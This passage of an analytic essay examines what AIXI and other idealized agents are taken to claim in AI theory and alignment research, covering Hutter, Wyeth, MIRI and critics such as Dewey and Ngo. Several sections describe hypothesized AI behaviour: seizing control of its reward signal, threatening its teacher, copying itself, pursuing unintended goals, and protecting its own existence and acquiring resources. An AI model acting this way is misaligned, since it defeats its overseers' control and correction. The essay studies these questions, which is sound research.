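Near the end of his retrospective, Hutter called AIXI "a gold standard for intelligent agents" that practical general-purpose programs "should aim for". This is the normative-standard reading. He also described AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition" than an algorithm, and he didn't offer it as a model of people. He thought human intelligence would probably be messy to model, whereas ideal rational behaviour could have a simple description.

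A standard can also guide design, and Hutter illustrated this by comparing AIXI with the minimax rule in games such as chess. The rule defines perfect play by assuming that each side chooses its best move until the game ends. No computer can search that far in chess, so programs look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate who is winning. Hutter wanted researchers to derive workable agents from AIXI in the same way. One such agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, had learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

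He reports this in his abstract by writing that "AIXI is able to learn from scratch to play" these games. But the agent that learned them was MC-AIXI-CTW, a computable program with a much narrower set of hypotheses. He also credits AIXI with its approximation's success in the paper's section on approximations, in nearly the same words. He names MC-AIXI-CTW as the agent that played only in the closing discussion.

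Hutter came closest to the approximate-description reading when he compared his theory to string theory. He suggested that AI researchers could regard existing methods as "effective approximations" of universal AI, just as physicists can treat a narrower theory as an approximation to a more fundamental one. Physicists usually support such a claim with a derivation that shows under which conditions the deeper theory reduces to the narrower one. AIXI*tl* and MC-AIXI-CTW have something like this because their designers started from AIXI. For methods invented independently, someone would have to work out the connection, which Hutter doesn't do in his informal overview.

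He also used AIXI to think about future machines, such as the humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, described above, that might threaten its teacher. He thought it would probably improve itself, because that would increase its reward, and copy itself if it believed the copies would serve its goals. It probably wouldn't tamper with its own reward system, which he likened to taking drugs, because it would then die early and lose reward in the long run. He left open whether it would be friendly or a psychopath, and called the subject "essentially unexplored terrain".

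Hutter concluded that the theory of AIXI has the potential to give "definite answers" about "the social behavior of super-intelligences", because AIXI is completely formal and mathematicians can analyze what it would do. That is a good reason to expect definite answers about AIXI, but to get answers about other superintelligences, we would also have to know that they resemble AIXI in the relevant ways. Hutter assumed this without saying so, and it is the assumption that matters most for AI safety.

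The retrospective also supports a more modest use. Hutter pointed out that a one-line rule, repeated many times, can generate an endlessly detailed fractal, and he saw no reason why intelligence couldn't also have a simple source. Planning is built into AIXI's formula, but he expected other abilities to emerge from it. For example, he thought AIXI ought to be creative because creative people tend to be more successful, though he noted that nobody had proved this. This argument is about what reward maximization could produce in principle, so it fits the hypothetical-pattern reading.

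### From foundation to endpoint

Between the retrospective and the 2024 textbook, Tom Everitt and Hutter defended the theory as a foundation for AI, comparable to set theory in mathematics or the universal Turing machine in computer science. They saw it as a strength that AIXI avoids some unrealistic assumptions about the environment, such as that its rules never change. They also expected the theory to provide formal results about the motivations of AI systems and ideas for building practical agents.

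Turing machines show how an idealized model can serve as a foundation for reasoning about real machines. Laptops lack a Turing machine's endless tape, but if no Turing machine can solve a problem, no laptop can either, because a Turing machine can compute anything a laptop can. Similarly, AIXI's upper bound applies to real machines because their behaviour is among the options AIXI outscores. Results about motivation don't carry over in the same way, because a machine that scores lower than AIXI might be pursuing reward less skilfully or might be pursuing something else.

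Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) mix the same uses in their textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" and provide algorithms for approximating it, with one technique for updating beliefs efficiently and another for planning by sampling possible futures. They close by asking whether superintelligent agents can be built, whether such agents are inevitable and what the consequences might be. In his endorsement, Legg recommends the book to anyone who wonders whether it is possible to "mathematically define and study artificial superintelligence".

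Hutter discussed the theory the same month on a podcast, Cartesian Cafe (2024). According to the episode notes, "artificial superintelligence" would be a more appropriate term for AIXI than "artificial general intelligence". The notes also list large language models, along with much simpler methods, among AIXI's computable approximations.

By 2026, the limiting-case reading had become explicit. Genewein and colleagues place universal AI at the "endpoint" of a continuum of machine intelligence, beyond human-level AI and superintelligence, and think this provides "some formal grounding" for studying what lies between. They describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up existing systems, finding new methods, combining large numbers of agents, and using AI to improve AI. All four could raise a system's score on Legg and Hutter's measure. But a large collective of agents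 might score very high and still lack AIXI's consistent pursuit of one goal, so knowing the endpoint doesn't settle what happens along every route to it.

### Wyeth's case for AIXI as a model

In his post *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth contrasts researchers who hope eventually to turn their theory into code with those, like himself, who want to draw conclusions about safety from an abstract model of a superintelligent agent. His example is the conclusion that an agent like AIXI would probably seize control of whatever issues its reward.

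He thinks the model is suitable partly because AIXI is uncertain about the world but has no limits on its computation, which he considers roughly right for an agent much smarter than anything it has to deal with. He adds that models like AIXI have already "taken the limit" of increasing intelligence, so a conclusion drawn from them shouldn't fail merely because the machine gets smarter. He acknowledges that they leave out where that increase starts. He also notes that AIXI differs from current practice because it plans to obtain reward, while systems trained by standard reinforcement learning carry out behaviour they have already learned.

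Wyeth is fairly comfortable using such models to predict why a safety plan will fail, but wants more support before concluding that a plan will work. A reply to his post places theories on a scale from theorems about an AI system's exact code to AIXI, which bears little resemblance to that code, so anyone using AIXI needs a separate reason to believe that real systems share its properties. Wyeth gives informal reasons of this kind.

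Wyeth admits that he mixed up modelling and implementation in an earlier post, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?*. That post compares agents built on language models to AIXI, with the pretrained network in place of Solomonoff's predictor and a search through lines of reasoning in place of AIXI's search through possible futures. The comparison treats AIXI as an approximate description of systems that already exist. The first stage of training looks to him like an approximation of Solomonoff's method, but he notes that developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback "and who knows what happens".

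### Making AIXI's limits rigorous

Wyeth thinks the theory of AIXI should be a central paradigm for agent foundations. People often say, usually informally, that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent. In his sequence of posts *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth proposes to state these alleged failures mathematically within the theory. He expects that many of them can be repaired there or "do not arise in practice at all".

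One obvious way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations. Many researchers assumed this would fail, because AIXI's actions are uncomputable and so lie outside the hypotheses it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tested the idea in a very simple environment, where each observation repeats the agent's last action. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never settle on this rule. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

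They also found a partial remedy. Solomonoff's prior leaves some probability unassigned because some programs stop producing output. If the prior is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this also holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem. The informal complaint was therefore partly right, but the proofs show more precisely where the problem lies.

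*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) proposes a more ambitious repair, using the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave. Wyeth explains that AIXI would never learn to stay out of those rooms, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them. It would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly. His modified agent predicts its own actions and plans only one step ahead, so it can learn that it loses control there. The agent relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device.

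The modification deals with radiation but creates a problem that AIXI didn't have. Suppose the agent wants to reach another island and can swim there easily. It might refuse to jump into the water because it isn't sure that it will choose to swim once it is in. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in its own future choices would act almost optimally, but he later marked the theorem as broken, so his proposed solution has no working proof.

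Wyeth's example of a failure that may not arise in practice comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent can take one prize from a box, or get all ten by doing a very demanding computation. If the computation makes the agent too hot, the box destroys the prizes. Soares argued that AIXI can't handle this because it doesn't represent itself as running on hardware. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn from experience the effects of running demanding ones. This is a good defence of AIXI as a starting point for design, but it doesn't defend the ideal model, because that model never heats up.

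In the same post, from July 2025, Wyeth says he has given up part of his original hope, that AIXI theory could directly address bounded rationality, the problem of how to act well with limited computation. An agent with infinite computing power has no use for a calculator or scratch paper, so we can't learn from it when to use them. Studying approximations might still help, and he adds that this is "sort of how the model is intended to be used".

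Wyeth also warns that the limit of increasing computing power may be "path dependent", because it might matter how quickly the agent's power grows compared with its environment's. His argument for AIXI as a model of superintelligence relies on such a limit. To complete it, he would need to specify how the two grow and show that the behaviour he cares about persists in that limit.

### Ideal agents without a theory of bounded ones

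Wyeth returns to bounded agents in *We are confused about agency*, a post that drew a long discussion in 2026. The title is a common slogan in agent foundations, and he is about 65% confident that it is wrong. He thinks agency is more like biological life, with some general principles and hard limits but many different mechanisms. In his view, researchers are confused about particular aspects of agency, such as what would make one system reliably let another correct it.

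One critic replied that the current paradigm, expected-utility maximization, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one has yet to be found. Wyeth answered that expected-utility maximization "works quite well for ideal agents" and that he doesn't expect "a very clean theory for bounded agents". Different aspects of agency might need different models, as in Weisberg's multiple-models idealization.

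Another participant argued that a correct theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of unbounded agents as the bounds are relaxed. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory would have to do this, but pointed out that it doesn't follow that a clean theory exists. His logic is right. But physicists can calculate how far off the vacuum answer is for a falling body, and if bounded agents have no comparable theory, we would have to measure rather than calculate how far a real system is from the expected-utility ideal. Wyeth attributes his doubts to intuitions and models from theoretical computer science, so the question remains open.

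### Which readings the theorists have stated

AIXI's theorists have said explicitly that it is a design to approximate. This is advice to builders, who can test it by seeing whether the resulting agents work well, so it isn't a reading in the sense used here. The table covers the claims about how AIXI relates to real or possible systems.

| Reading | Status | Basis in the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Normative standard | Stated outright | Hutter offers AIXI as a definition of AI in 2003. Hutter in 2012, Hutter and colleagues in 2024 and Wyeth and Hutter in 2025 all use the phrase "gold standard". |
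| Limiting case | Stated outright, with informal support | Genewein and colleagues call universal AI an endpoint, and *Modeling versus Implementation* describes AIXI as having taken the limit. Wyeth warns that the limit may depend on the path. |
| Approximate description | Stated for existing methods, only implied for future superintelligences | Hutter regards existing methods as approximations, and *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?* compares language-model agents to AIXI. Neither gives a way to calculate the errors. |
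| Hypothetical pattern | Implied | Hutter argues that many traits of intelligence could emerge from one simple formula. |
| Minimal model (Batterman and Rice) | Barely implied | *We are confused about agency* suggests that different kinds of agents tend to solve common problems in similar ways, but has no proof that their differences are irrelevant. |
| Minimal model (Strevens) | Absent | None of these texts separates the parts of AIXI that produce a behaviour from those that make no difference to it. |

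## What have alignment researchers meant by ideal agents?

Hutter wanted AI researchers to build agents that come as close to AIXI as possible. The researchers who used his model to think about AI risk did not want this, because they expected a real AIXI to be a catastrophe. In the subtitle of his Arbital entry on the model, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a senior researcher at MIRI, described it as "an (evil) superintelligent AI" that could be built with unlimited computing power and a page of code. He and his colleagues still used ideal agents, and their explanations of why don't all fit one reading.

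### The perfect rolling sphere

Yudkowsky thinks people have to understand AIXI before anything more complicated, and he compares it to the perfect rolling sphere in a physics lesson. The sphere is a Galilean idealization, since students later put back the bumps and the air resistance. Strevens would require the details left out of a minimal model to make no difference, but physics teachers don't say this about the bumps, and Yudkowsky doesn't say it about AIXI's false assumptions. He lists four things that AIXI illustrates, starting with the "Cartesian boundary problem", the trouble caused by AIXI's sealed border with its environment.

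So the passage best fits the idea of a first step toward realism. But it claims less than the approximate-description reading, because it is only about the order in which people should learn things. Chemistry students often start by picturing electrons circling a nucleus like planets, which helps them even though electrons don't move that way. Yudkowsky's entry doesn't claim that real AI systems are roughly like AIXI or that researchers can correct for the differences, and the approximate-description reading requires both claims.

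Other items on his list require other readings. One is the orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. AIXI supports this because its formula works whatever the reward is for, and a single example is enough to show that something is possible. Another is that an agent might seize control of its own reward signal. This could be a warning about what some agents would do or a forecast of what advanced AI systems will do, but the entry is too brief to tell which.

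Arbital files AIXI under the method described in a longer entry, *Unbounded Analysis*, which is to work out what a program would do on an impossibly large computer. MIRI's favourite example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could ever play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and moves in chess don't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal line of play. A machine didn't beat the world champion until 47 years later, but Shannon already understood what kind of work a chess program has to do, which Poe had not. Faster hardware won't help with a problem if nobody can write a program that would solve it even with unlimited computing power.

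The entry also credits AIXI with making arguments harder to evade. Hutter had specified the whole agent, so when someone pointed out that it would try to seize its reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant something else.

Anyone who studies idealized agents has to choose which difficulties to leave out, and it is easy to choose badly. Suppose an AI wants to build a successor that keeps its goals. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate each candidate exactly to see what the candidate does. This solves the problem as stated, but an agent must be larger than any agent it simulates in full, so each generation would be weaker than the last. The case that matters is an AI that builds something smarter than itself. The remedy is to add the missing difficulty to the problem by requiring the agent to approve a successor without working out everything the successor will do.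 Researchers spent roughly nine years on this problem, known as tiling agents, before anyone tried to turn it into running code.

Each round of work on tiling agents resembles de-idealization in that it puts back something the previous version left out. It differs from de-idealization in physics, where researchers put friction back because real balls don't roll as the simple model predicts. Researchers on tiling agents had no real self-improving system to check against, and they put back whatever still confused them.

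### Laws and tools

Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of what an ideal is for in a 2018 essay, *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. It starts from a Twitter exchange in which the writer David Chapman described rationality as a bag of tricks for different situations. Chapman suspected that the real disagreement was over whether a standard of reasoning that nobody could meet is useful.

Yudkowsky answers with the example of a maze. Every maze with a way through has a shortest path, but a walker inside can't see it. She may do best to keep her left hand on the wall, which gets her out as long as walls connect the entrance to the exit. Suppose the owner truthfully tells her that the right-hand turn ahead is on the shortest path. If she plans to go back to following the wall afterwards, she should ignore him and turn left, because breaking the rule once could leave her circling an island of wall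 forever. But since she knows a shorter path exists, she also knows her method can be improved, which might inspire her to write a phone app that maps the maze.

In Yudkowsky's terms, the left-hand rule is a tool and the existence of a shortest path is a law. A law determines the best answer even when nobody can compute it. He thinks that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and the coherence theorems are laws in this sense. LessWrong's page on *law thinking* adds that people can judge their rough methods by how well they match the optimal criteria.

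This is the normative-standard reading, though Yudkowsky prefers to describe laws as facts that become ideals only when somebody wants something. His example is the Carnot cycle, the most efficient heat engine that thermodynamics allows. Between a boiler at 500 kelvin and surroundings at 300, no engine can turn more than 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of the heat into work. This law holds for all engines, whether or not anyone cares about efficiency. But it holds both for an engine that is 35% efficient and for one that is 2% efficient, so a buyer who knows only the law can't tell which one she is getting.

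The same is true of agents. To predict what a system will do, we have to know its goal. The shortest path, for example, is no use to someone in a wheelchair if it includes stairs. We also need a reason to think the system gets close to the best available answer, and some idea of how close. Engines that approach the Carnot limit do so because engineers work at it and customers pay for fuel. Training or self-improvement would have to bring an AI system close to its ideal. When guessing at MIRI's motives, gsastry, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly distinguished the claim that an ideal reasoner is like a Carnot engine from the claim that advanced agents will act more like ideal ones.

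Yudkowsky grants that people who think in laws can forget the conditions under which those laws hold. He imagines someone at a trading firm who assumes that mortgage-backed securities behave independently because that makes the mathematics neater. This person proves that the safest securities will almost never default, and bankrupts the firm. The proof is valid, but the person was wrong to treat a convenient assumption as an approximate description of the market.

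MIRI has sometimes used the word "normative". An abstract in *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, a page about MIRI's research, describes functional decision theory as "a normative theory of decision-making". In this theory, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in its copies.

### Becoming less confused

Yudkowsky's colleagues usually described their aim as understanding, and said fairly plainly that they didn't plan to build the agents they studied. Nate Soares wrote in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that the point of understanding a problem formally "is not to run the resulting algorithms". MIRI picked its problems by asking what researchers still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler.

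Soares's example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write a program for this goal, even for a computer that size. AIXI's method doesn't help, because it runs each hypothesis as a program without examining how it works, and reads off only the predicted reward. That is enough if the environment supplies the reward. But nothing inside the program is labelled as a carbon atom, so the agent can't estimate how much diamond a predicted future contains.

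In this argument, AIXI marks the limit of what researchers know how to do in principle. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use it similarly, calling it "a bit of a foil". They contrast Alexei, who like AIXI acts on his world from outside, as a video game player does, with Emmy, who is part of hers. AIXI also inspires them, because they feel they understand how Alexei works and would like to understand Emmy equally well. But they chose AIXI as a foil because an embedded agent differs from it, so they can hardly have meant it as an approximate description of one.

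MIRI called the general aim "deconfusion". *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares and other MIRI staff, 2018) describes it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares recalls thinking about infinity at the age of ten. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals nothing. Georg Cantor and later mathematicians worked out concepts that prevent this confusion, and students can now learn them. MIRI wanted to do the same for words like "optimization" and "alignment". Soares and his colleagues add that solving their research problems wouldn't directly tell anyone how to build a safe AI.

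In *Comment on decision theory*, Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, writes that MIRI works on decision theory to fill holes in our understanding of what good reasoning is, not to make AI systems "decision-theoretic, whatever that would involve". He argues that engineers might produce a capable AI by trial and error, much as evolution produced human beings without using probability theory, but that they would be "flying blind". He compares the situation to rocketry, where building a rocket looks nothing like discovering the law of gravity but goes much better if somebody has discovered the law first.

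It is hard to tell whether deconfusion treats a model as a representation of anything. Cantor's theory removes a confusion without representing any physical object. Somebody could similarly use AIXI to work out what she means by "goal", and no fact about real AI systems would then count against her. Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, helps rocket engineers because gravity pulls on rockets. Likewise, a theory of counterfactual reasoning, which is reasoning about what would happen if one acted differently, will help an AI's builders only if the AI has to reason this way. Bensinger thinks it will, and calls such reasoning central to what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). So he assumes something about the tasks real systems will face, but leaves open how they will carry them out.

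Soares had made nearly this distinction before the 2018 update, after the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers. One reviewer thought MIRI expected reliable reasoning in AI to resemble logical proof. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that the systems he had in mind needn't be any more like theorem-provers than people are, and that advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based". He used logic because it was the simplest formal setting for studying a reasoner that can't deduce everything its knowledge implies, and he expected any AGI to face problems that require reasoning under this limitation.

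Another of his replies is harder to reconcile with this modest position. When a reviewer expected real agents to rely on heuristics, Soares answered that heuristics approximating something that wouldn't work probably won't work very well either. This inference from the ideal to the real system isn't safe in general, because an ideal can fail for reasons that arise only at the extreme. For example, a straight slope gives the wrong length of carpet for every real staircase, however small its steps. Soares himself agreed with a reviewer that sound probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the difficulties with self-reference that affect formal proof, and he noted that people more or less manage to trust themselves.

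### One good design or every agent in a class

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, suspected that many of his disagreements with MIRI's Abram Demski came from a difference in purpose. Wentworth (2019), in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, points out that somebody who wants to build an agent needs only one design that works. She will want the strongest guarantees she can get, even if most possible agents lack them. Somebody who wants to describe existing agents has to cover every system in a class, but can accept much weaker properties, provided that real systems have them. A designer therefore tries to prove that some agent has certain properties, while a describer tries to prove that any agent with certain properties must also have others.

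Wentworth's example is logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A sensible reasoner who can't yet compute some distant digit of π should think it as likely to be a 3 as a 5. A logical inductor eventually reaches such beliefs with finite resources. Wentworth considers this a major step forward for designing agents, but it helps very little with describing existing ones, because bacteria and cats probably don't have logical inductors inside them. He thinks people probably don't either, though he admits this is more debatable.

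By this test, AIXI and the expected-utility agent are different sorts of thing. AIXI is a single design, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers every agent whose preferences meet its four conditions. We would have to check that a trained network meets those conditions before applying the theorem to it, whereas applying a result about AIXI's behaviour would require an argument that the network shares the features of AIXI that produce that behaviour.

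Wentworth had the impression that most people at MIRI, at least in the embedded agency group, were on the design side, though he invited correction. He was interested in describing organisms, neural networks and markets. He thought AI safety needed theories of both design and description, but that description mattered more directly for human values, because an AI meant to serve people has to work out what physical beings want.

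MacDermott (2023), in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, divides agent foundations research along almost the same line. He sums up the normative branch as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI". It works on four problems from *Embedded Agency*, all of which AIXI escapes by standing outside its world:

- Decision theory: AIXI's actions affect the world in a well-defined way, but an embedded agent has to work out which implications of its choice matter, such as what the choice implies about its copies.
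- World models: AIXI can consider every possible world in full detail, but an embedded agent is smaller than the world it has to model.
- Delegation: AIXI never changes, but an embedded agent can rewrite itself or build successors, and has to make sure that they share its goals.
- Subsystems: AIXI has no parts, but the parts of an embedded agent might have goals of their own.

Researchers in the descriptive branch, where MacDermott puts Wentworth, hope to start from something like a network's weights or a model of a squirrel's cells and identify the system's goals, if it has any.

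According to MacDermott, researchers in the normative branch once hoped to understand the ideal well enough to build a safe AGI by hand, "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". By 2023 he thought this hope had mostly gone, because ordinary machine learning was advancing too fast for anyone to finish building one that way. He still thought it reasonable to hope that the ideal is easier to understand than real agents and provides most of the insight. But that depends on how close agents come to the ideal in practice. He lists this question under the descriptive branch and finds no counterpart to it in the normative one.

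A commenter on MacDermott's post called normative research largely misguided and expected that theories built without data would not describe the systems that matter. MacDermott's reply to another reader applies here too. He wrote that working out a perfect chess algorithm is a different task from summarizing how some arbitrary program plays, which somebody could attempt without knowing the rules. If so, the fact that real programs don't follow the perfect algorithm is no objection to it. But a researcher who had found that algorithm would still have to study a particular program to learn how it plays.

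### What they predicted about real systems

Critics have accused these researchers of expecting real AI systems to resemble their ideal agents. Much of what the researchers wrote about how such systems would work internally suggests otherwise. In 2018, Soares and his colleagues worried that a system trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's numbers, might end up pursuing something very different from what its developers had trained it for. Evolution had similarly selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented birth control. AIXI can't fail in this way, because it pursues reward by definition. The idea that real AI would be messy was older. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI Strategy* (2013) guessed that the fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms".

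The 2018 update also gives a good argument against a crude version of the limiting-case reading. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, reason only about a board. Soares sees no need to worry that they would take over the world, even if they ran on an implausibly large computer. More computing power would make them better at their games but wouldn't make them anything like AIXI.

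The same people were more willing to predict what advanced systems would do. In a footnote to *MIRI's Approach*, Soares wrote that a system will have trouble steering the future if it doesn't model the world, predict outcomes and rank them "somewhere along the way". He called this three-part picture "a fine first approximation" and added that real agents wouldn't keep the steps cleanly separate. This is the approximate-description reading, but applied to a much looser model than AIXI, one that doesn't include optimal prediction or a search through every possible future.

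Soares went further in 2016, writing that any sufficiently advanced AI system is under pressure to correct irrationalities in its reasoning, because mistakes get in the way of almost any goal. If a safety measure relies on the system making a particular mistake, the system may learn to stop making it. To do so, the system must have fairly stable goals and be able to notice the mistake and change itself. Even then, the pressure may not make it an ideal agent. The walker in the maze is right to keep her hand on the wall, although the rule often takes her off the shortest path. Similarly, a system with limited computing power might keep a rule that looks irrational by the standard of an unlimited agent, because following the rule takes less computation than replacing it.

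*Unbounded Analysis* gives a more cautious version of the limiting-case reading, in which increasing an agent's power "may sometimes" bring its behaviour closer to ideals. Early chess programs made strange moves that revealed how they worked, whereas modern ones just seem to make good moves to a human onlooker. The example is persuasive for chess, where the programmers chose the goal and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. It doesn't show what goal a more general system would have, or whether it would have one that stays the same across situations.

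The boldest prediction comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI researchers quote in Taylor and colleagues (2016). He expected any sufficiently capable intelligent system to protect its own existence and acquire resources in order to succeed at its task. Because this claim covers every such system, by Wentworth's standard it takes more than the study of one ideal design to establish. So critics are right that MIRI researchers have made descriptive claims about how advanced AI will behave, some of them sweeping, though they are wrong if they say that MIRI expected future AI to work like AIXI internally.

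### Minimal models and multiple models

Nobody in this group explicitly offers AIXI or the expected-utility agent as a minimal model. Yudkowsky came close in an email that Soares attached to his 2016 comments. The email was about utility indifference, a proposal for making an AI indifferent to whether people press its off switch. Yudkowsky expected researchers to recognize the open problem first, then solve it for unlimited computing power, and only much later find a version that works with real machine learning. He thought the techniques that survived would have "very simple cores", and that the complicated parts of the theory "will not carry over to real AIs". Strevens also separates the part of a model that matters from the part that doesn't, but he is sorting the causes of something that already happens, while Yudkowsky was predicting which parts of a solution engineers could eventually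 use.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lucius Bushnaq wrote that we can use expected utility theory to identify which systems are usefully modeled as making decisions, but not to describe the algorithms inside them. The less coherently a system acts, the longer the utility function we need to describe it. A strong chess program needs only a very short one, since "it wants to win" predicts much of what it does. A program that also loses on purpose at odd moments needs a list of exceptions, and with enough exceptions, the list is no shorter than a record of its moves.

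Bushnaq's proposal resembles Batterman and Rice's version of the minimal-model reading. But they would also ask why the differences between the systems don't matter, and the fact that a short utility function fits many systems doesn't explain that. Until somebody explains it, the proposal is closer to what Buchak calls formalism, the view that utility is a convenient way to write down a pattern of choices.

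The philosopher Adam Bales comes closest to a multiple-models reading. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, he argues that the limitations of our models of AGI should encourage "a pluralistic approach". But he says this while criticizing the standard argument that sophisticated systems will be expected-utility maximizers, so he isn't speaking for the researchers who rely on that model.

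## What did critics take the models to claim?

Much of the public criticism of ideal-agent research has appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Its usual target is highly reliable agent design (HRAD), MIRI's research program on ideal reasoning and decision-making, with AIXI as an example. The critics knew the research well but disagreed among themselves about what it was supposed to show, as did its defenders.

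### Dewey's search for a precedent

In 2017 Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had to decide how much of MIRI's research to support. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), he takes HRAD to aim at a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and decide, perhaps an expanded version of AIXI. As he reconstructs the argument for HRAD, designers who lack such an account will make many mistakes, even small mistakes could be catastrophic, and nobody may be able to step in once a system is capable enough. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed argument, but none of their attempts seemed both faithful to MIRI's views and persuasive.

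Dewey looked for a case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped somebody predict, avoid, explain or fix a fault in a real one, and found none. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were very close to what HRAD was meant to produce, but neither seemed to have proved applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought MIRI's argument needed much stronger support. He also doubted that it would help to call a neural network an approximation of Solomonoff induction, because the description might be correct in theory without showing how the network works or how it might fail.

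He put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. AI researchers had also shown little interest in it. Given both points, he estimated that mature HRAD had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if researchers did little other alignment work. He saw more promise in training systems to reason as people do, or in ways that people approve of, and he lowered his estimate to 10% when he took that alternative into account. He still wanted to support some HRAD work, partly because few other funders would. He expected it to apply least well if advanced AI came soon and resembled the machine learning of the time. The leading systems today are trained networks, so that condition largely holds.

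Dewey was judging HRAD as something engineers could apply to a real system through a series of good approximations, which is close to the approximate-description reading. Hutter had made such a claim for AIXI when he offered it as a design to scale down and called existing methods approximations of it. MIRI's researchers had not made that claim. They used AIXI to identify the limits of their understanding, and Dewey agreed with them that it was unsatisfactory. His remark therefore doesn't contradict anything MIRI said about AIXI, but it does describe a poor track record for the kind of theory MIRI hoped to produce.

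Soares replied that AIXI was the wrong precedent because it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalties for complexity and search through a tree of possible moves, and added little for someone who knew the parts. He preferred the examples of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes. Machine learning researchers find Bayesian justifications useful, and he expected a good theory of reasoning under limited deduction to be useful in the same way. This is the normative-standard reading. But Dewey had asked about complete theories of an AI system, and Soares answered with partial theories of reasoning, computation and communication. His answer helps MIRI's case if HRAD yields more results like Bayes's rule, but not if the value of HRAD depends on fitting all the results together into one agent.

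Soares also corrected Dewey's account of the danger. He was worried about small early decisions that are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, and that choice is still a major source of security holes. Soares didn't expect AI code to need a proof of safety or to be free of bugs, and he thought a serious flaw would most likely just stop the system from working.

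One commenter on the post gave a good example of how a standard can help engineers. Programs that run several processes at once often fail because two processes change the same data, or because each waits forever for the other. To prevent this, engineers write requirements in a formal language called temporal logic, such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". These requirements don't cover speed, memory or the user interface, and they aren't a program. HRAD might similarly produce requirements for part of an AI system.

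Two participants in the same thread read Solomonoff induction differently. Paul Christiano, whose ideas had shaped Dewey's preferred alternative, pointed out that it has reliability problems much like those of machine learning. In both cases, a hypothesis can fit all the data so far and then go catastrophically wrong in a new situation. He took this as a reason to look for remedies that work for both. Another participant answered that if Solomonoff induction has this flaw, it is probably the wrong ideal, and researchers should look for a better one. Christiano was using the model to study a fault that real systems share, as someone might on a minimal-model reading, so the flaw made the model more useful to him. The other participant was treating it as a standard, and the flaw made it less useful for that purpose.

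### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, traced his doubts about agent foundations to a mindset that he called "realism about rationality". He said that a realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings.

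Ngo listed some ideas that seem natural to such a realist: that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, that there is an ideal decision theory, that advanced AI will very likely be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are very bad even when nobody can say what harm they will do. He explicitly didn't count AIXI as the simple theory, because it works by brute force. Similarly, the laws of physics are simple and cover everything an animal does, but they aren't a useful description of biology.

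Modeling people as consistent agents with beliefs and goals works well enough in everyday life, and someone might then use the model to imagine a much smarter agent with the same beliefs and goals. Ngo also wondered whether this is like using Newton's physics as an approximation to relativity, which works except in extreme cases, or like cavemen using their everyday sense of how things move to reason about outer space. In the terms used here, he was asking whether the model can be de-idealized by making known corrections, as Newton's physics can, or whether we would have to start again, as the cavemen would.

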